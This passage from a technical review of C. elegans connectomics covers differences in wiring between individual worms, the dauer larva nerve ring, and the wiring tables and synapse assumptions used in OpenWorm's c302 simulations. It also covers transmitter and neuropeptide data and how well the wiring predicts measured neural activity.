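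Synapses fit the same model. Where two cells touched on all four sides, a target connection formed on each side with a probability above 90%, and any other connection with a probability of 20 to 30%. Brittin and colleagues conclude that the worm has a precisely wired core circuit within a variable background.

The model was tested on the two adults from Witvliet's study. N2U and JSH had 450 connections that appeared on the left and right sides of both worms. The model predicted that about 380 of these would also appear on both sides of both new adults, and 389 did. It also predicted that about 330 of the connections found in N2U and JSH would be absent from both new adults, and 374 were. This is strong evidence for a shared core, because different people had annotated different worms.

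The model assumes that the two sides of a worm are independent samples and that all targets are equally likely to form. It includes only synapses at reproducible contacts, so its proportions are not directly comparable with the 50% from the three adults. Brittin and colleagues estimate that researchers would need about ten worms to identify all the core contacts.

Cook, Kalinski and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative connectomics of two distantly related nematode species*, compared ten *C. elegans* samples with two adult heads of *Pristionchus pacificus*, a predatory roundworm whose lineage split from that of *C. elegans* at least 100 million years ago. Here too, many pairs of neurons touched in every sample, but few pairs had a synapse in every sample.

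Even the contacts between neurons change in places as a worm grows. In *Exploring neurodevelopment via spatiotemporal collation of anatomical networks with NeuroSC* (2025), Koonce, Emerson and colleagues compared contacts in existing images of seven worms, ranging in age from hatching to adulthood. They grouped neurons by how similar their contacts were and found the same four layers at every age, but some neurons moved between layers. NeuroSC is their online tool for viewing cells, contacts and synapses together.

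AIM and PVQ, for example, touch along much of their length in a newborn worm. The AVF neurons are born near the end of the first larval stage and then grow between AIM and PVQ, reducing the contact. AIM and PVQ keep their synapses where they still touch, and AIM also forms synapses with AVF. AVF's connections were not sorted into stable, dynamic and variable because AVF is born after hatching.

### The dauer larva

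Under harsh conditions, a young larva can become a dauer, the survival form that Thomson had sectioned by accident. In *Comparative connectomics of dauer reveals developmental plasticity* (2024), Yim, Choe and colleagues reconstructed the nerve ring of one dauer from 364 sections. A neural network detected the release sites, and people checked the results. The map has 181 neurons and 6,371 chemical synapses, which form 2,200 connections, including those onto muscles.

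The group found 499 connections between neurons in the dauer that were absent from ten earlier datasets. These made up more than 25% of the dauer's connections, whereas an average of about 9% of the connections at other stages were unique to that stage. The dauer data come from one worm and were annotated with a different method, so some of the 499 may be particular to that worm or result from the software.

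Other experiments support some of the changes. Dauers stand on their tails and wave their bodies to catch a ride on passing animals, a behaviour called nictation that depends on the IL2 sensory neurons. In the dauer map, four of the six IL2 neurons connect strongly to RIG. Yim and colleagues confirmed these synapses with fluorescent labels, and dauers nictated less after the group destroyed RIG. They also found an extra branch on the two lateral IL2 neurons in all 20 dauers they examined under a light microscope, but in none of 20 ordinary fourth-stage larvae, so this part of the rewiring is clearly not peculiar to one worm.

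### What the newer maps leave out

The only body-wall muscles in Witvliet's data are those of the head and neck. The data leave out most of the ventral nerve cord and the rest of the body behind the brain, and they include no males. The developmental changes and individual differences found in these data could also exist in the circuits for crawling, but we can't tell from these data.

Witvliet and colleagues annotated gap junctions only where they were most visible, and without the agreement rule, because their specimens did not show them reliably. The partial results are in NemaNode, the group's online database, but the analyses exclude them. The 43% and 50% figures therefore apply only to chemical connections, and the study does not show how much electrical coupling differs between worms.

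Neither the dauer map nor NeuroSC extends beyond the head. *Connectomes*, a 2025 commentary in *eLife* on a new whole-body map of a marine worm larva, still cites Cook et al. 2019 as the whole-body connectome of *C. elegans*.

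## Which datasets did OpenWorm use, and what did its models have to supply?

Members of OpenWorm compiled an early wiring table themselves in a spreadsheet. The project later replaced it with data from Scott Emmons's laboratory at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, because this was the most recent version of the connectome that the project knew of. Steven Cook shared the data privately before the 2019 paper came out. The data covered the synapses and gap junctions between neurons, and the neurons that contact each muscle.

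c302 is OpenWorm's software for generating models of the nervous system from a connectivity table. Gleeson, Lung and colleagues (2018), in *c302*, gave users a choice between Varshney's 2011 spreadsheets and the Emmons laboratory's data on WormWiring, which were more complete but still unpublished. One setting switches between them. For the crawling model in their paper, Gleeson and colleagues used the WormWiring data for the hermaphrodite and overrode some of the connections by hand. Their model therefore rests on a preliminary version of the 2019 connectome.

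It is harder to tell which table later c302 models use. According to Open Source Brain's *c302*, a record of changes to the code, the developers switched in May 2025 to the table readers in the ConnectomeToolbox (cect), OpenWorm's Python package for loading published connectomes in a common format. This changed which package loads the tables, but not necessarily the data in them. OpenWorm's policy on wiring data, *DD020* (2026), is inconsistent. It says in one passage that the neural circuit design uses an older reader, UpdatedSpreadsheetDataReader2, and in another that it uses Cook's hermaphrodite data. OpenWorm's *Dataset* page for a related older table, herm_full_edgelist.csv, warns "Do not use!" Reproducing a c302 result therefore requires the name of the reader and the version of the package.

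OpenWorm's *C. elegans Connectome Toolbox* (2026) reached version 0.3.5 in September 2026. In February, its maintainer said a preprint about it was nearly finished, but the preprint does not seem to have appeared yet.

### What the toolbox loads

Some of the toolbox's dataset names are misleading. According to OpenWorm's *Validation status of C. elegans Connectome Toolbox Data Readers*, the dataset called White_whole is effectively Varshney's 2011 table with the pharynx added, so "White" and "Varshney" agree only because they share the same data. Durbin's files for N2U and JSH, which the toolbox also includes, are closer to the 1986 map.

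For Cook et al. 2019, the toolbox uses the corrected matrices of July 2020. OpenWorm compared them with the originals and found that all the changes for the hermaphrodite were to gap junctions. Cook's group added two, each with a weight of 400, between the PVD sensory neurons and a non-neuronal cell in the head. They removed one between BDUR and PLMR, and made three others symmetric, which the original had listed in only one direction. None of these changes involves the head muscles that Witvliet's group found to be misidentified, so OpenWorm's default table probably still has those errors.

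### Can a second worm check a crawling model?

Under the 2026 policy, simulations use Cook's hermaphrodite data by default, and Varshney's table is for comparison with older work. The policy also requires modellers to repeat simulations with dataset 8, one of Witvliet's two adults. The simulated worm should still crawl forward, at a speed within 30% of its speed with Cook's data.

Dataset 8 cannot support this test on its own because it covers the brain and lacks most of the ventral nerve cord. In c302's crawling model, 37 of the 39 neurons are motor neurons of that cord. According to the policy, dataset 8 has about 300 neurons, which is far too many for a map of the brain alone.

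If a modeller attached the brain from dataset 8 to Cook's ventral cord, both simulations would have the same cord, so similar crawling would be poor evidence that the result holds for another worm. Dataset 8 is a better check on circuits inside the head, at least for chemical synapses. The toolbox also loads the dataset's gap junctions, which Witvliet's group left out of their own analyses as unreliable.

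Varshney's table is not much help with crawling either. It comes largely from the same animals as Cook's, and the toolbox's reader assigns every neuromuscular junction to a single generic muscle cell, so a simulation that uses it cannot make individual muscles contract in turn. A more informative test would be to vary the many connections onto muscles that Cook and colleagues extrapolated and see whether the simulated worm still crawls.

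### From a table row to a simulated synapse

*Homogenized C. elegans Neural Activity and Connectivity Data* (Simeon, Kashyap and colleagues, 2024) reproduces some rows from an OpenWorm table. One row lists two chemical synapses from ADAL to AIBR, with glutamate as the transmitter. To simulate these synapses, a modeller also needs to know whether they excite or inhibit AIBR, how much current they pass, how quickly the current rises and falls, and how the two cells respond electrically.

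A common model of a synapse gives the current into the receiving cell as:

I = n × g × s × (E − V)

Only *n*, the number of synapses, comes from the wiring map. *g* is the conductance of one synapse when fully open, and *s*, which depends on the sender's activity, is how far the synapse is open, from 0 to 1. *V* is the receiver's voltage, and *E* is the voltage at which the current would stop.

In a c302 network of the pharynx, Gleeson and colleagues set *g* to 0.01 nanosiemens (nS). At that value, the two synapses from ADAL to AIBR would total 0.02 nS. If AIBR is at −50 mV and glutamate opens channels with *E* at 0 mV, the current is at most 0.02 × 50 = 1 picoampere and excites the cell. If glutamate instead opens chloride channels with *E* at −70 mV, the current is −0.4 picoamperes and inhibits the cell. The worm has both kinds of glutamate receptor, so the table row is consistent with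 either case.

c302 has a simple default rule for the sign. If the sender's transmitter is GABA, the connection is inhibitory. Otherwise it is excitatory, so c302 would treat ADAL's synapses onto AIBR as excitatory.

The conductance of a connection is the baseline *g* multiplied by the number in the table. Cook's weights count sections rather than synapses, so ADL's connection onto AVA would get 13 times the baseline under a synapse count but 22 times under Cook's weights. A modeller who changes tables should therefore readjust the baseline.

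For the time course and the cells, c302 has several sets of parameters:

| Set | Model of each cell | Chemical synapses | Gap junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | adds up input, fires at a threshold and resets | triggered by spikes | triggered by spikes |
| B | as A, with a variable that tracks the firing rate | triggered by spikes | electrical |
| C | one compartment with ion channels | triggered by spikes | electrical |
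| D | many compartments with ion channels | triggered by spikes | electrical |
| C1 and D1 | as C and D | continuous | electrical |

Gleeson and colleagues consider continuous synapses a better approximation for the worm, whose synapses release transmitter in graded amounts. In every parameter set, all neurons have the same electrical properties, and all muscles have the same properties as each other but different ones from the neurons. The available muscle models draw on recordings of potassium and calcium currents in the worm's body-wall muscles.

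Nobody knows how much of the detail of real neurons a simulation needs. *OpenWorm* gives the example of the RIA interneurons, in which calcium signals within parts of the cell encode head movements. A model with a single compartment for each RIA neuron could not represent these local signals.

In a model with many compartments, the position of a synapse also matters, because a signal weakens as it travels along a fibre. Adjacency matrices do not include positions. Zhao and colleagues (2024) took the distances between synapses and cell bodies from Witvliet's reconstructions. According to OpenWorm, they found that an inverse Gaussian distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail, fitted these distances well. Modellers can use the curve to place synapses at realistic distances overall, but it does not give the position of any particular synapse. The distances come from the brain, so using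 them for the ventral cord also assumes that distances there are similar.

### The crawling model

Gleeson and colleagues used c302 with parameter set C1 to model forward crawling. Their model has the two AVB interneurons, 18 motor neurons of the DB and VB classes, which excite muscles, and 19 of the DD and VD classes, which inhibit muscles. These neurons connect to 95 body-wall muscles. They gave every connection the same weight, regardless of the number in the table, because the true strengths were unknown.

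They also departed from the default rule for signs. DB and VB release acetylcholine, so that rule would make all their synapses excitatory. In the model, however, DB excites VD and inhibits DD, while VB excites DD and inhibits VD. Gleeson and colleagues describe these signs as preliminary assumptions that need experimental testing.

Much of the model's activity came from inputs the group added. A current kept AVB active throughout the simulation. Rhythmic pulses drove the first seven muscles in each of the four rows along the body, since the model leaves out the neurons that control the head. Other pulses drove DB1 and VB1, in place of a hypothetical rhythm generator. The group also added excitatory links between neighbouring DB neurons and between neighbouring VB neurons to stand in for proprioception, by which a motor neuron senses that the body in front of it has bent.

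Over five simulated seconds, waves of calcium activity travelled through the muscles from head to tail, as they do in a crawling worm. So c302 can produce such waves, but this is weak evidence that the wiring explains crawling, because the modellers supplied the rhythm and some of the links that pass it along the body, and they report no comparison with scrambled wiring.

### Predicting signs from genes

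Better data on transmitters and receptors could replace some of the guesses about whether synapses excite or inhibit. Wang, Vidal and colleagues (2024), in *A neurotransmitter atlas of C. elegans males and hermaphrodites*, engineered 16 worm strains with fluorescent markers for genes involved in making or transporting transmitters. The markers show which neurons probably use each transmitter, and some neurons appear to use more than one.

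The toolbox combines this atlas with Cook's wiring, giving 2,756 acetylcholine connections, 1,334 glutamate connections, 506 GABA connections and 150 betaine connections for the hermaphrodite. c302's default rule would make only the GABA connections inhibitory, about 11% of these entries. The combined dataset gives every connection a weight of 1, so a modeller who loads it for the transmitters loses Cook's section counts. An experimental "unified" version, which has an OpenWorm *Dataset* page, draws on the same sources and includes weights, but the 2026 policy advises against using it for production simulations because it may still change.

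A transmitter alone does not determine a synapse's sign, as the glutamate example shows. Fenyves and colleagues (2020) therefore combined the sending cell's transmitter with the receptor genes active in the receiving cell. They predicted a sign for more than two thirds of the chemical synapses they considered. About one in five of the predicted signs was inhibitory, roughly twice the share under c302's rule, though the two figures cover different sets of connections. These predictions are less certain than recordings, because a cell can have both excitatory and inhibitory receptors for the same transmitter, and gene activity does not show which receptors are at a given synapse.

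### Signals that bypass synapses

c302's 2018 models also leave out extrasynaptic signalling by neuropeptides and monoamines. Bentley and colleagues (2016), in *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, released lists of possible connections of this kind. In the toolbox, they include 1,176 for dopamine, 492 for serotonin, 228 for tyramine, 56 for octopamine and 7,078 for neuropeptides. All have a weight of 1, so they give no indication of strength.

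In *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) built a much larger peptide network. They started from a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 possible peptide-receptor pairings and kept those in which a low concentration of the peptide activated the receptor, which left 92 pairs of peptide and receptor genes. They then used data on gene activity in individual neurons to identify which cells could send each peptide and which could receive it.

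The group also had to decide how far peptides travel. In their short-range version, two neurons can be connected only if their fibres share a bundle, such as the nerve ring. The mid-range version requires only that they share a region of the body, such as the head. A stricter version, which limited signals in the nerve ring to neurons in the same layer, did not fit the data because 21 of the 23 receptors tested appeared in at least one neuron that touched no source of the matching peptide.

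Even the short-range network contains 34% of all possible connections between neurons, compared with 2.5% for the synaptic network. The 1,522 pairs of neurons that have both a chemical synapse and a peptide connection account for only about 5% of the short-range peptide connections. But the worm has only about 2,300 synaptic connections between neurons, so roughly two thirds of the pairs connected by synapses may also communicate by peptide.

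A modeller should not add all of these peptide connections at full strength. They show where a signal is possible, but not whether a neuron releases the peptide or how much reaches the receiver. The network probably also misses some real connections, because the group used a strict cutoff for gene activity and could include only receptors with a known peptide.

### How well does the wiring predict activity?

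Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel in living worms. They used light to activate one neuron at a time and recorded calcium levels, a sign of neural activity, in the other neurons of the head. Of the 23,433 pairs of neurons measured, the toolbox keeps the 1,150 (about 5%) whose responses have a false discovery rate below 5%.

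The atlas includes the sign of each response. For example, activating AVBR slightly lowered the activity of AVEL, which makes sense because AVB helps drive forward crawling and AVE backward crawling. But the signal may have passed through other neurons, so the response does not give the sign of a direct synapse.

Randi and colleagues found that the measured signals differed from the predictions of models based on anatomy. Using mutants, they showed that extrasynaptic signalling accounts for part of the difference. The atlas predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomical models did.

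The results are strong evidence that synapses alone are not enough to simulate the worm. However, anatomical models also need assumptions about whether each synapse excites or inhibits, about conductances and about the properties of cells, so their errors do not all come from the wiring data.

Varshney and colleagues had already suggested that a wiring diagram is probably necessary to understand a nervous system but may not be sufficient. The two newer datasets fit this view better, because neither could replace the wiring map. Fenyves and colleagues needed a map of synapses before they could assign signs to them, and Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues used electron microscopy to work out which neurons have fibres in the same bundle.

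### Fitting models to wiring and activity

Some researchers now estimate the missing values from recordings. Moza and Zhang (2025) built *CeDNe*, software that combines wiring, molecular data and activity recordings, and can adjust a network model to fit the data better. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) repeats Randi's experiment in a simulated network, stimulating one neuron at a time and comparing the responses with the measured ones. Without stimulation, the neurons for forward crawling settled at higher activity than those for reversing, so the network favours forward movement.

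Fitting a model to recordings can hide errors in its wiring, because a stronger connection elsewhere may compensate for a missing one. Matching those recordings is therefore weaker evidence that the wiring is right than correctly predicting data for a neuron or stimulus that the modeller left out of the fit.

Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 11 imaging studies. The collection covers about 900 worms, but 577 come from one study that identified an average of only eight neurons per worm. The group also built a "consensus" connectome using each connection's largest weight from any source. This method keeps every connection that a single annotator marked by mistake, and it mixes Cook's section counts with synapse counts from other maps. Connections that recur across worms would be a safer starting point for fitting models.
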